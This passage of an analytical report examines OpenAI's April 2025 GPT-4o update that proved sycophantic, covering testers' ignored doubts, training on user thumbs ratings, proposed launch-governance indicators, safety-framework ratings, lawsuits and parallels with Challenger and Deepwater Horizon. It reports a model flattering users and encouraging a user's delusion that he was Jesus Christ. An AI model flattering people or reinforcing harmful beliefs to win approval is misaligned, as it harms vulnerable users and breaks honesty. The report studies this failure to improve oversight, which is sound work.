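The return rate had also gained importance quickly. Turley recalled that when OpenAI hired a company to track ChatGPT's usage in early 2023, some colleagues asked why it would matter whether people used the product. People involved in training GPT-4o told The Wall Street Journal, in an article reprinted by To Vima as *Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model*, that staff credited the model with big jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025. A version that brought people back even more often would have looked like further progress.

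### A vague doubt and a named hazard

Ignoring a vague doubt is a different failure from ignoring a named hazard. The available evidence is consistent with at least three versions of events, and an assessor would have needed different indicators to detect each one.

| What may have happened | What went wrong | Where an assessor might have seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Testers felt uneasy but could not say why | OpenAI had no agreed way to weigh a doubt without a number attached | Interviews about what became of testers' earlier doubts |
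| Testers discussed sycophancy with each other, but decision-makers heard only that HH felt off | The warning lost its content on the way up | A comparison of the Slack channel with the notes for the launch decision |
| Testers told decision-makers that HH was sycophantic | Decision-makers accepted a known hazard because users liked the model | A log of concerns and the replies to them |

OpenAI's account best fits the first row. If the Slack channel existed before the launch, the Times account rules out that row, but it does not show which of the other two is correct.

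The remedies differ too. In the first case, a sycophancy test might have been enough, because it would have turned an unexplained feeling into a measurement that decision-makers could weigh against the A/B results. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's main conclusion was that it urgently needed such tests, and that it sped up work it had already begun. In the third case, a test would have added a number to a warning that decision-makers already understood. That might still have helped, since numbers are harder to dismiss, but the more serious problem would have been that nobody who objected could stop the launch.

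The Slack channel shows that staff openly discussed a flaw in their own product, but not that they challenged decisions. An assessor who found it before the release could also have mistaken it for the second sign in Measure 8.3, clear communication and challenge of decisions. To find out whether the discussion amounted to a challenge, the assessor would have had to ask whether anybody with authority over the launch read it, and what they did next.

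### The version OpenAI restored

OpenAI told users on 2 May that they now had an earlier version of GPT-4o "with more balanced responses". That version, GG, was probably more balanced than HH, but it was also one of the updates that Altman had criticised. The Journal and the Times both report that OpenAI went back to a March version, so the newsletter that named the November 2024 version was probably wrong. The Journal adds that the model remained sycophantic.

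OpenAI could have restored a version older than GG, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. So within days of putting good metrics ahead of its testers' doubts, the company accepted some sycophancy in exchange for better performance. The second decision was easier to defend, because GG was an improvement on HH and OpenAI needed a version it could restore quickly. But Altman had by then named the problem in public, so nobody could say this time that it was too vague to name.

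GG also affects what we can infer from the testers' mild language. It was the default model while OpenAI was preparing HH, so testers and trial users were presumably comparing HH with GG. If GG was already too flattering, HH could seem only "slightly off" and still be far from what the Model Spec required. Likewise, an indicator that tracked changes from one release to the next would have missed any sycophancy GG already had.

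Neither account mentions testers' doubts about GG. The testers may have had none, or nobody may have asked them because GG's release did not end in public embarrassment. The March emails suggest that users were already having troubling conversations before HH existed, so an assessment of the April launch alone would have started too late.

### What is still not public

Several facts that would help to distinguish between the three versions of events are missing from both accounts.

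- Neither account identifies who made the decision. OpenAI wrote "we decided". Turley oversaw the update, but that does not establish that he had the final say or that he heard the testers' doubts himself.
- The number of testers who objected is unknown. OpenAI refers to "some" expert testers, while a member of Model Behavior attributed the view to the team. Nobody has said whether any of them asked for a delay.
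- OpenAI has not disclosed the size or length of the A/B test beyond saying that it involved a small number of users. It has also not said how much better HH did on preferences or return visits. The length matters because emotional reliance takes time to develop. The MIT study ran for a month, and a trial of a few days could not have shown the same effects.
- It is not known whether the testers wrote their objections into a launch record, or whether anyone replied. The Slack channel suggests that some written discussion exists.
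- Nobody has reported when the channel opened, who could read it, or whether the people who looked into the March emails ever spoke to the people testing HH.

The first and fourth gaps matter most for judging OpenAI's culture. If a named executive read the testers' objections and answered them with reasons, that would show a working process that reached the wrong result, but if nobody answered them, that would show that expert testing had little real influence.

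### Later testimony and the courts

The most important addition since the two main accounts is a Wall Street Journal story from December 2025, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), which describes how OpenAI trained GPT-4o on its users' preferences. The blogger ziyunli quotes the relevant passages. ChatGPT showed people pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI used their choices in training. Staff called this method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Because it succeeded, engineers kept relying on these signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

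This is the closest thing on record to a named hazard that staff raised in advance, and it concerned the training method rather than one version of the model. It is unclear from the quoted passages when staff gave the warnings, who received them or whether they related to HH. If they came before April 2025, testers at the end of the process were noticing an effect that colleagues had already predicted from its cause, and an assessor would have had two separate chances to find the concern.

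Joanne Jang, then the head of Model Behavior, also pointed to training, saying in a public question-and-answer session on Reddit that OpenAI "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it incorporated user feedback, according to Georgetown Law. Jang was well placed to describe what the testers had told the company, but her remark explains only why HH was sycophantic, not why OpenAI released it.

Lawsuits could fill more of the gaps, because courts can force companies to hand over internal records, but so far they have mostly repeated what was already public. In the complaint that dates OpenAI's research, Tech Justice Law, a legal advocacy organisation, represents Michael Lines, a man with bipolar disorder who attempted suicide after weeks of conversations in which GPT-4o encouraged his belief that he was Jesus Christ. On sycophancy, the complaint draws on OpenAI's own posts and the Times investigation.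 It alleges that Altman "personally overruled his safety team", but about the original launch of GPT-4o in May 2024. If a court upheld that allegation, it would be evidence of an earlier override but would not show who approved HH.

The complaint also quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI was describing the April update, but Lines's crisis came in March. Altman's remark about the last couple of updates could be more relevant to Lines's case, depending on which version he was using.

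Florida's lawsuit comes closer to naming a decision-maker. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Altman "has personally chosen which ChatGPT features are greenlit". The state alleges this "upon information and belief", meaning it believes the claim but does not assert it from personal knowledge. The claim is also about features in general, so it cannot establish what Altman did in April 2025. Florida quotes the same public admission by OpenAI about that episode, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*.

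On 14 October 2026, eight other state attorneys general announced lawsuits against OpenAI. They present the sycophancy of some of its models as evidence that it manipulated users to increase engagement (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). In California, judges are handling many of the private lawsuits in a single coordinated proceeding. If OpenAI has to produce its launch records in any of these cases, lawyers could compare them with the company's account for the first time.

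There are signs that OpenAI's internal records of the decision could become public. In September 2026 a court unsealed internal messages by Turley in a copyright case, but they were about the threat ChatGPT posed to news publishers, according to Katz (2026) in *OpenAI's Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an 'Existential Threat'*. A subpoena that 42 state attorneys general served on OpenAI on 12 June 2026 is more directly relevant. It requests records on sycophancy and user retention, among other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Those two subjects cover both sides of the April decision. But investigators often keep such records confidential, so the public may see them only if a state uses them in court.

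## What process records would have shown

OpenAI has not published its launch record for HH, so outsiders cannot audit the launch decision. But several weaknesses that let HH through existed weeks earlier, in OpenAI's list of tests, its usual way of settling disagreements and its choice of measurements. An assessor with access to records of these could have expressed each weakness as a number or a yes-or-no answer. Six indicators would have covered most of the weaknesses.

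| Indicator | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Behaviours with a blocking check ÷ behaviours the company says its models should avoid |
| Delay | Days between the company naming a hazard in writing and a blocking check for it taking effect. If no check exists, days since the naming |
| Conflict rule | One point for a written rule on what happens when metrics and expert judgement disagree, one if the company wrote it before the results came in, and one if the people who want to launch must prove their case |
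| Override rate | Objections overruled ÷ objections raised, reported with the share of overruled objections that got a written reason |
| Outside warnings | Warnings that reached a launch review ÷ warnings in a sample the assessor picks |
| Independence | Launch measures that training did not optimise ÷ all launch measures |

### Coverage and delay

In its report of 2 May, OpenAI described enough of its testing for a small worked count.

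| Behaviour | Specific test before launch? | Could the test stop a launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Helping a malicious user do harm | Yes | Yes |
| Hallucination | Yes | Mostly no |
| Deception | Yes | Mostly no |
| Sycophancy | No | No |

Coverage of the four behaviours is 75% if every test counts and 25% if only blocking checks count. Four behaviours are too few to estimate OpenAI's real coverage, but they show how much the figure depends on whether non-blocking tests are included.

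Without that word, the indicator would have wrongly reassured an assessor. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (12 February 2025) said the company had begun gathering prompts to test how well its models follow "each principle in the Model Spec". OpenAI published the prompts and reported that its models followed the document much better than its best system had in May 2024. An assessor could have concluded that coverage was close to complete. But OpenAI did not say that a bad result would delay a release, and in May 2025 it confirmed that no deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy.

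The denominator is harder to settle. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in the 11 April version in force at the launch, gives each principle a level of authority. Nobody can override a platform-level rule, whereas hints in the conversation can override a guideline. "Don't be sycophantic" sits between them, as a default that users can switch off only by asking. A company could sensibly reserve blocking checks for platform-level rules and still miss sycophancy. If it instead counted every principle equally, a rule about stating assumptions would weigh as much as one about flattering people in distress.

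OpenAI also conceded in the document that its products "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", so a check that required perfect compliance would block every release. A workable check would block a candidate only if it were worse than the version it replaces.

So the percentage is less useful than the list of gaps behind it. An OpenAI manager could have compiled that list before 24 April, and it would have included sycophancy, along with other gaps that did no visible harm that month. OpenAI has since closed the testing gap, at least on paper, by releasing Model Spec Evals in 2026, its first suite for testing models against the whole Model Spec. It described the suite as a complement to the evaluations that inform its release decisions, so the suite raises the share of principles with a test but not necessarily the share with a blocking check.

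Each gap can also be measured by how long it lasted. OpenAI had named sycophancy as a fault by 12 February 2025 at the latest, when it published the expanded *Model Spec*. The change was prominent enough for The Decoder to report in a headline that OpenAI "wants ChatGPT to be less sycophantic". When the release of HH began 71 days later, OpenAI still had no check for sycophancy.

The 71 days were roughly one release cycle, since OpenAI had been releasing a major GPT-4o update about every ten weeks, and a delay of that length would not alarm many managers. Counting launches gives a clearer signal, because GG had already gone out without a check since the naming and HH was about to follow.

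The average delay across hazards can also mislead. Suppose a company added checks for three hazards after 30, 40 and 50 days, and has left a fourth unchecked for 400 days. The average delay for completed checks is 40 days, which excludes the fourth hazard because it still has no check. An assessor should list the unchecked hazards and how long each has gone unchecked.

The indicator also gives companies a reason not to name hazards, because the clock starts only when they do. One remedy is to start it when outside researchers publish a usable test. For sycophancy that was 2022, so the interval would be more than two years instead of 71 days.

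### Who had to prove what

When metrics and expert judgement disagree, the outcome may depend on who has to prove their case. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) trace how the burden of proof shifted at NASA before the loss of Challenger.

On the night of 27 January 1986, engineers from the contractor Morton Thiokol warned NASA that cold weather could make the O-ring seals in the booster rockets fail. NASA launched the next morning, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven astronauts. Engineers had seen eroded O-rings after earlier flights, but each safe return made the erosion look more acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which people repeatedly break a safety norm without disaster until doing so seems normal. NASA had once required evidence that a flight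 was safe, but by 1986 schedule pressure had led it to require the people urging caution to show that it was unsafe.

Barkett and colleagues argue that the same reversal has happened at AI companies, where those arguing for caution must overcome those arguing for speed. OpenAI's account of HH fits this argument, because the company asked whether the testers' doubts were enough to hold the update back, which made launching the default.

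For other risks, OpenAI put the burden of proof on those who wanted to launch. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, commits the company not to deploy a model with "High" capability in areas such as biological weapons until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. OpenAI updated that policy on 15 April, so it was applying opposite defaults to different hazards in the same month. In May it acknowledged that its review of general model behaviour had been "less robust and formalized" than its review of tracked safety risks.

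The comparison with NASA is imperfect because a standard can erode only if it once existed, and there is no sign that OpenAI ever required proof that an update's personality was sound. GG is the better parallel. Its release drew no public outcry, and it became the baseline for judging HH, although Altman would later call it too sycophantic. Barkett and colleagues write of their own wider case that "consistency is not proof".

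The default matters so much because even a small chance that the testers are right can justify a delay. Let *p* be the probability that they are right, *H* the harm from releasing a faulty model, and *D* the harm from holding the launch for a week to find out. If a week is long enough to find the fault, the delay is worthwhile when *pH* > *D*, or when *p* > *D/H*. Suppose a faulty release does 20 times as much harm as a week's delay. Then waiting is justified if the chance that the testers are right is above 5%, which is far less certainty than a demand for proof would require.

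OpenAI expected HH to be a fairly subtle update, so it would have lost little by waiting a week. But it could also reverse a bad release quickly, which lowers *H*. Even so, when experienced testers say a model feels off, the probability of a bad release is probably still above a threshold of a few per cent.

Campos and colleagues offer a way to write such a rule in advance, pairing a threshold for a measured risk with a threshold for the control that must be in place once the risk reaches that level. For flattery, the rule might delay the launch until somebody has investigated if a candidate model praises weak work more often than the current model by a set margin, or if two testers independently report a problem with its manner.

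An assessor could have asked OpenAI at any time before the launch for its rule on launches with mixed evidence. OpenAI's later description of the choice ("We then had a decision to make") suggests that it had no rule to provide. This would have been easy to establish and would have counted against OpenAI, but it would have applied equally to every such launch.

### Counting the overruled objections

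Barkett and colleagues propose that companies formally document safety objections, answer them in writing, and escalate them outside the management chain that is under pressure to ship. They propose this because in all three disasters they studied (Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes), people raised concerns through the proper channels and their organisations followed proper process in overruling them.

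Such a log would make the override rate easy to calculate, but deciding what counts as an objection is harder. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, linked from its Preparedness Framework, tells staff to speak up about something that "feels off" if it might break the law or company policy or create a serious health or safety risk. The testers used almost the same words about HH. But OpenAI also tells staff to raise concerns through normal dialogue where they can, and the testers did that. A count of formal reports would therefore probably have shown no objections to HH.

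The definition needs to include any fault that an assigned reviewer reports, in any form, whether or not the reviewer asks for a delay. HH alone would then give an override rate of 100%, based on one case. Even a longer record would still give an imprecise rate. If a company had overruled eight of ten objections, the 95% confidence interval for its underlying rate would run from about 44% to 97%. GPT-4o had five major updates in its first year, so one product would take years to yield a precise figure.

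No particular rate of overruling testers is correct, because managers should often overrule testers who object to everything. A falling rate could mean that managers listen more, or that testers now raise only the objections they expect to win. The number of objections per launch helps distinguish these explanations.

The written reasons would have been more useful than the rate. The day before the release, a log of each objection and the response to it would have shown either an unanswered doubt about HH or an answer that somebody could examine. The answer would presumably have been that users in the trial liked the model. That reason looks weak next to a complaint about the model's manner, because people can like a manner that is bad for them. The log would have been specific enough for a manager to act on that day.

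OpenAI already kept similar records for other hazards. Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, recommends what safeguards a launch needs. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary. No public evidence shows that OpenAI kept such records of the vibe check.

Such a log might also have linked the testers' complaint to the staff warnings about overusing preference signals, if those came before April.

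### Whether outside warnings reach the review

The March emails reached OpenAI's most senior people, but there is no evidence that they reached anyone reviewing HH. None of the evaluations OpenAI described in its launch review draws on complaints about the version already in use.

Barkett and colleagues use the term "structural secrecy" for the way hierarchy and the division of labour keep safety information from the people who need it. At Three Mile Island, the information never reached those with the authority and knowledge to act. At OpenAI, by contrast, the people with authority had the emails, but the testers, who had the knowledge to interpret them, may never have seen them.

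To measure this, an assessor could pick 20 warnings from the three months before a launch and try to trace each to the launch file. The sample should include user complaints, outside research and the company's own studies. For HH, two obvious candidates were the emails and the study with MIT linking heavy use to worse outcomes. If neither appeared in the file, both would score zero.

Choosing which warnings to sample takes judgement, because a company with 500 million weekly users receives many strange emails. In March nobody could know that these were the important ones. They stood out because many strangers described the same experience and Altman thought the emails odd enough to forward. A sample limited to warnings that a senior person had already forwarded would be small and hard to dismiss.

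An insider could have run this exercise before the launch, and an auditor with access to executives' email could have repeated it. Reviewers would have learned from it which kind of conversation to test, though it would not have shown that HH was worse than GG.

### When the training measure is also the judge

To judge independence, the assessor lists the measures that favour a launch and removes any that training has already pushed upwards. OpenAI named three kinds of A/B evidence: thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Thumbs ratings went directly into HH's training. Side-by-side preferences are probably ruled out too, because the Journal reported that OpenAI trained models on users' choices between paired answers. That leaves usage patterns as the only independent measure, and even usage could rise because people enjoy praise.

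This would have been the most specific warning of the six, because it shows that the model was likely to err towards pleasing users. It is also a reason to give the testers' judgement more weight, since that was the evidence furthest removed from the new reward signal. Their disagreement with the A/B test was therefore a reason to doubt the test.

OpenAI's primary reward signal may have provided another independent measure. Engineers could have used it alone to score HH and GG on the same prompts. A lower score for HH would have suggested that the model had given up other qualities to gain user approval. OpenAI has not said whether anyone made this comparison.

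OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance, which is reasonable. An evaluation can be independent of training while using the same standards, as long as the model has not been trained on the test questions.

Only insiders could have calculated this indicator, because it requires knowledge of the training recipe. OpenAI did not disclose that it had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a training signal until after the rollback. It later admitted that its release notes had included too little information about the changes.

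### What an outsider could have read before 24 April

| Public by 23 April 2025 | What a careful reader could learn | What remained hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Model Spec, February and April versions | OpenAI regarded sycophancy as a fault, and its products did not fully meet its own standard | Whether any check on sycophancy could stop a launch |
| Announcement of 12 February | OpenAI had test prompts for every principle | What it did with bad results |
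| System cards | How OpenAI tested big new launches | How it tested updates such as HH |
| Preparedness Framework, 15 April | Most incremental updates fell outside its scope | How OpenAI reviewed what fell outside |

The Preparedness Framework was the most informative document because it explained what OpenAI would not track. It defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A tracked risk also had to be measurable, and its harm had to be immediate or impossible to remedy. Emotional reliance on a chatbot develops slowly, is hard to measure and affects people one at a time, so it fits these criteria badly. The framework covered incremental updates only if their capabilities rose unexpectedly and significantly.

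OpenAI also removed persuasion, a risk it had tracked under its earlier *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. It said it would handle persuasion in other ways, including through the Model Spec. A reader comparing the two documents could have noticed that OpenAI was moving persuasion from a process that could stop a launch to one with no published power to do so.

Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that downgrading the risk was a mistake "given the increasing persuasive power of LLMs". An anonymous AI safety researcher defended the change, saying OpenAI could deal with malicious persuasion through its terms of service and that the risk is hard to evaluate before deployment. Neither was talking about flattery, though the researcher's second point also applies to HH. But if a risk is hard to test for before launch, something else, such as expert judgement,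 needs to be able to stop the launch.

Companies can also steer outsiders towards the risks they already track. On the day it published the new framework, OpenAI filed a *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), part of an international reporting scheme. Its answer on how it classifies AI risks began with the Preparedness Framework.

Barkett and colleagues suggest a test that needs only public documents. A company that is learning would change its policies when new safety information arrives, while one that is normalizing deviance would loosen them when competitors move. The April revision gives a mixed result. OpenAI dropped persuasion, gave safety drills a lower priority, and added a clause that lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It also replaced its promise to keep searching for unknown categories of catastrophic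 risk with a narrower promise to review its categories periodically or when it learned something significant. But it began to track AI self-improvement and introduced formal reports on capabilities and safeguards.

An outsider could therefore have formed a reasonable suspicion about coverage and the burden of proof, and could have begun timing the delay. Assessing the other indicators required inside access. Testing the public model would have helped only partly. *SpecEval* (2025) later did this systematically, using 2,360 prompts to test 16 models against the rules that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish for their own models, and found consistent discrepancies. An outsider could have tested GG this way in April, but nobody outside the trial could test HH before its release.

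### How ratings of documents scored OpenAI

Some organisations already score such documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. OpenAI came second with 33%, one point behind Anthropic, and scored 20% for culture.

| Criterion | OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Tone from the top | 25% |
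| Risk culture | 10% |
| Speak-up culture | 25% |
| Protocols for go/no-go decisions | 75% |
| Committee that advises management on risk | 90% |

OpenAI's 20% for culture was slightly above the median for the twelve companies, so it may not be the warning that this exercise is seeking. Culture also counts for only 2.5% of the total. If OpenAI had scored 100% for it, its overall score would have risen from 33% to 35%.

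The high scores are more informative. OpenAI earned 90% for the Safety Advisory Group, but HH was almost certainly outside the group's remit. OpenAI's leaders also appoint the group's members and can make decisions without them, even on matters within its remit. OpenAI earned 75% for written go/no-go protocols, but no comparable protocol seems to have governed the decision on HH.

The SaferAI researchers acknowledge these limits. They scored what companies had written in their frameworks, without judging whether the processes were good or whether anyone followed them. They cite xAI, which scored 58% for culture but released its Grok 4 model without a model card, despite having committed to share evaluation results.

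Reading only one document per company can also make a company look worse than it is. The researchers marked OpenAI down because its framework lacks a promise not to retaliate against staff who speak up, but its separate *Raising Concerns Policy* has a section on non-retaliation.

Small differences in judgement change the scores a lot. *Indicator Risk Governance*, a July 2025 table from the Future of Life Institute that uses the same criteria, gave OpenAI 12% for culture. The whole difference from the other rating came from speak-up culture, which scored 1% instead of 25%.

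Two scores outside the culture heading come closest to registering the April failure. OpenAI got 0% for searching for unknown risks before launch and 10% for spotting new kinds of risk after deployment, which is roughly what the March emails called for. Most of the other companies also scored 10% or less on both, so the result would not have singled OpenAI out. The scores also depend on the text of the framework, so they would have been the same if OpenAI had listened to its testers and held HH back.

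Broader ratings did not clearly reflect the failure afterwards either. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), published three months after the rollback, gave OpenAI a C overall and a C- for governance and accountability. Its B for current harms was the highest of the seven companies. The Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) raised OpenAI to a C+ overall and a C for governance. That edition's company survey includes 16 questions on whistleblowing policies, which concern formal reports more than a tester's remark that a model feels off.

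### Complete records, poor decisions

The main objection to process records is that an organisation can complete every one of them and still decide badly. Barkett and colleagues make this their central claim, arguing that deviance becomes normal while people follow the rules, so adding rules is unlikely to be enough. HH supports their argument. OpenAI ran its offline evaluations, consulted its experts and conducted an A/B test, and later wrote that it had thought it had "all the right ingredients in place". An auditor who checked that those steps were completed would have passed the launch.

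Completeness is the wrong thing to measure in process records. A file can contain every required test and still show that none of them covered sycophancy, that nobody answered a tester's doubt, or that the deciding measure came from the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used to train the model. Test coverage, the override log and the independence of the measures are useful indicators because they connect the records to the release decision.

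The objection still has some merit, because people can learn to write reasons that look good. A manager who must answer each objection can paste in the same sentence about positive user feedback every time. Barkett and colleagues therefore want objections to go to someone outside the chain of command that is under pressure to ship. For frontier risks, OpenAI's board has a safety committee that can reverse a launch decision, but HH would have had no obvious route to it.

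Staff can also stop recording their doubts. If a tester who writes one down gets a stock reply and a reputation for slowing things down, testers will raise later doubts only in conversation. The log will then contain fewer doubts as the culture gets worse, and nobody reading it can tell whether testers had fewer doubts or had stopped writing them down.

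## What staff surveys would have shown

An anonymous survey can reveal doubts that staff no longer write down. OpenAI may have surveyed its employees about safety in early 2025, but its published report on the episode does not mention a survey. Any claim about what one would have shown is therefore an inference from how the company and its employees have described the launch.

### Questions about speaking up

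Safety culture surveys usually include questions on whether people feel free to speak up. The survey indicator in Measure 8.3, by Samwald and colleagues, covers whether staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels for doing so, and know the company's safety framework. Lamar University's *Sample Safety Culture Survey Report*, a model report for offshore oil companies, similarly has a topic on whether personnel feel free to raise concerns without fear of retaliation.

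If the people testing HH had answered such a survey just before the launch, they would probably have said they were comfortable raising concerns, because they had just raised one. They would have known the channels, since expert testing was one of them. Anyone who understood OpenAI's Preparedness Framework well would have known that it did not cover updates like HH, so a high score on a survey question about it would have measured knowledge of a document with no bearing on the launch.

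All three questions could therefore have scored well days before a release that OpenAI came to regret. Those scores would have wrongly reassured an assessor, because the questions concern the moment when someone speaks up, and OpenAI's process failed after that.

Staff surveys would probably have shown good scores. However, nobody has reported that a tester asked for a delay. A person can be comfortable saying that a model feels off but much less comfortable saying that the company should hold back a version users like. The phrase "raising concerns" covers both, so an assessor could ask separately about voicing a doubt and recommending a delay. A much lower score on the second question would have been an early sign of trouble, even at a company where people talk freely.

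The usual questions are still worth asking, because in a company where staff are afraid, they may be the only ones that reveal it.

### The reassuring answers on the Deepwater Horizon

A similar survey came shortly before a much worse failure. On 20 April 2010 the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out while the Deepwater Horizon, a rig BP leased from Transocean, was drilling it. The explosion and fire killed 11 people and injured 17.

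Five weeks earlier, the inspection company Lloyd's Register had reviewed the crew's safety culture. Transocean commissioned the review in November 2009, after four incidents in which its workers had died, according to a Lloyd's Register statement published by Energy Voice. Two inspectors visited the rig from 12 to 16 March and held focus groups and individual interviews with at least 40 Transocean workers, according to the law firm Parker Waichman's summary of a New York Times report. Transocean had 79 employees aboard on the day of the explosion, so the inspectors had heard from the equivalent of roughly half a crew.

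The review concluded that "almost everyone felt they could raise safety concerns", a line also quoted in Government Executive's *Fear Kills* (2010). The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) includes a fuller extract, which describes a strong team culture and supervisors who backed anyone with a justified worry. But the workers expected action only on problems that people on the rig could fix themselves, and felt they had "little influence at Divisional or Corporate levels".

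An assessor who asked only whether the crew could speak up would have recorded an excellent result. The poor result came from a question about influence further up the company. OpenAI's testers may have been in a similar position, free to speak among colleagues about a decision that somebody else would make.

Other accounts of the same review are much more negative. *Spotty Record on Oil Rig Safety* (Harper's, 2010) quotes the Times as reporting that many workers feared reprisals if they reported mistakes or other problems. Workers also "often saw unsafe behaviors on the rig", and some blamed unreliable equipment on managers who put drilling ahead of planned maintenance. Both descriptions could be accurate if the crew trusted their supervisors on the rig but feared managers ashore, or if reporting a hazard felt safer than admitting a mistake. Transocean's managers could have been reassured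 or alarmed by the same review, depending on whose summary they read.

According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the crew judged safety on the rig by the rate of lost-time incidents, injuries that keep somebody off work. That rate can be excellent while the risk of a blowout grows. The crew also thought Transocean's method for planning risky tasks was sound, although investigators later found that people had not applied it properly at Macondo. OpenAI's engineers might have made the same kind of mistake. If a survey had asked them whether ChatGPT's releases were safe, many would probably have thought of the blocking checks against malicious users, which worked.

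Survey results can also come too late. The summary containing the reassuring passage covers Transocean's whole North America division and is dated 2 July 2010, ten weeks after the blowout on 20 April. It is unclear what managers ashore had learned from the March visit before the blowout.

BP had already received a far more critical assessment. After an explosion at its Texas City refinery in 2005, the safety board urgently recommended an independent review, and BP set up the Baker Panel, which reported in January 2007. The panel interviewed corporate managers and surveyed workers at BP's US refineries about process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and leaks rather than slips and falls. It found that BP had emphasised personal safety over process safety, had not created a trusting and open environment, and had not properly built process safety into management decisions. It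 also found no common culture across the refineries, which is a reason to be wary of a single company-wide score.

The Baker Panel combined a survey with interviews and reached a blunt diagnosis, but it started work after the refinery explosion and knew what to look for, so its results don't show that a survey would have given a warning. Its findings concerned refineries and could not have prevented the Macondo blowout unless BP had applied them to its drilling business. An assessment that BP commissioned after Macondo concluded that the company had "succeeded in creating a well elaborated safety culture". The assessor credited BP's policies and its efforts to learn from incidents, but did not check whether people had followed the policies at Macondo.

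### Which answers tracked trouble at nuclear plants

Single disasters cannot show which survey questions work best. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) compared survey answers from 63 US nuclear power sites, 97% of those operating. In summer 2010 the survey went to 6,333 people, about 100 chosen at random from each site, and 2,876 gave usable answers, an average of 46 per site.

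Respondents rated statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The researchers kept 60 statements and sorted them into nine groups, putting together statements that people tended to answer alike. They compared each site's average with 11 measures of performance, including unplanned reactor shutdowns, inspection findings and complaints to the NRC, for both 2010 and 2011, making 22 comparisons.

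Sites with better survey scores tended to have fewer problems. The overall score had a statistically significant correlation with performance in 13 of the 22 comparisons, ranging from −0.26 to −0.45. Squaring those correlations shows that survey scores can account for about 7% to 20% of the differences between sites. The surveys are therefore useful to a regulator watching 63 sites, but they cannot forecast one event at one site.

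The groups of statements differed in ways that matter for OpenAI. The F ratio in the table compares how much answers varied between sites with how much they varied within each site. It would be about 1 if the sites did not differ.

| Group of statements | Example, paraphrased | Average (1–7) | F ratio | Significant correlations, out of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal responsibility | It is my job to raise safety concerns | 6.54 | 1.42 | 4 |
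| Willingness to raise concerns | I am not afraid to report my own mistakes | 5.81 | 2.06 | 6 |
| Prioritising safety | Safety takes priority over production goals here | 5.98 | 3.17 | 7 |
| Management commitment | This site routinely rewards people who report safety issues | 5.07 | 5.09 | 13 |
| Questioning attitude | People promptly identify and report unsafe conditions | 5.93 | 2.65 | 14 |
| Decision-making | Decisions here take a cautious approach to safety | 5.98 | 3.29 | 15 |

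Almost everyone agreed that raising concerns was part of their job, so the researchers learned very little from that answer. The group of statements about willingness to raise concerns, which is closest to the usual survey question, was only slightly more informative. Statements about how the organisation treats concerns and makes decisions were more useful. The group that included rewards for reporting had the lowest average of the nine and varied most from site to site.

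However, the counts exaggerate the contrast. The average correlation with performance was about −0.21 for willingness to raise concerns and −0.26 for decision-making. Sites that did well on one group also tended to do well on the other, and in an analysis of all nine groups together, the questioning attitude group had the clearest links with performance. These results support adding questions about decisions, but not dropping the questions about speaking up.

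Morrow and colleagues note that their study relied on a single survey, so it cannot show that a better culture caused better performance. Its 48% response rate was well below the 70% that the IAEA wants. The survey results were linked more consistently to performance in the same year than in the year after, which is a disadvantage for an indicator that should give advance warning. The researchers also found no established score that separates a healthy culture from an unhealthy one, and do not know whether their results apply to other industries.

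Miller, Hammond and colleagues (2019), who also study the nuclear industry, reach a compatible conclusion. They advise organisations that want to change their safety culture to concentrate on how managers behave and make decisions.

### Six questions about what happens next

An assessor visiting OpenAI in early 2025 could have added questions about what happens after somebody speaks up. This section lists six possible questions, with the answers that would count as adverse and the most likely result among the people testing HH.

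| Subject | Question | Adverse answer | Likely result before the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last concern | When you last raised a doubt about a model before its release, what came of it? | A third or more of those who raised one got no reply or no reason | Unclear |
| Mixed evidence | If trial users liked a model but expert testers doubted its personality, would we hold the launch until somebody had investigated? | Fewer than half of the testers answer yes | Probably adverse |
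| Growth | In the past three months, has a usage target or a launch date made it harder to argue for a delay? | A quarter or more of any team answer yes | Possibly adverse among testers, favourable elsewhere |
| Untested faults | Which fault in our models do we discuss but not test for before release? | Two or more people independently name the same fault | Adverse, with sycophancy among the answers |
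| Authority | Who could stop a launch because of the model's personality? | Testers name different people, or nobody | Probably adverse |
| Last release | Given what you knew then, should we have released the last update when we did? | A third or more of the testers answer no | Unknown |

The thresholds are matters of judgement. A company should set them before it sees the answers, because otherwise managers can always find a reason to accept a poor result.

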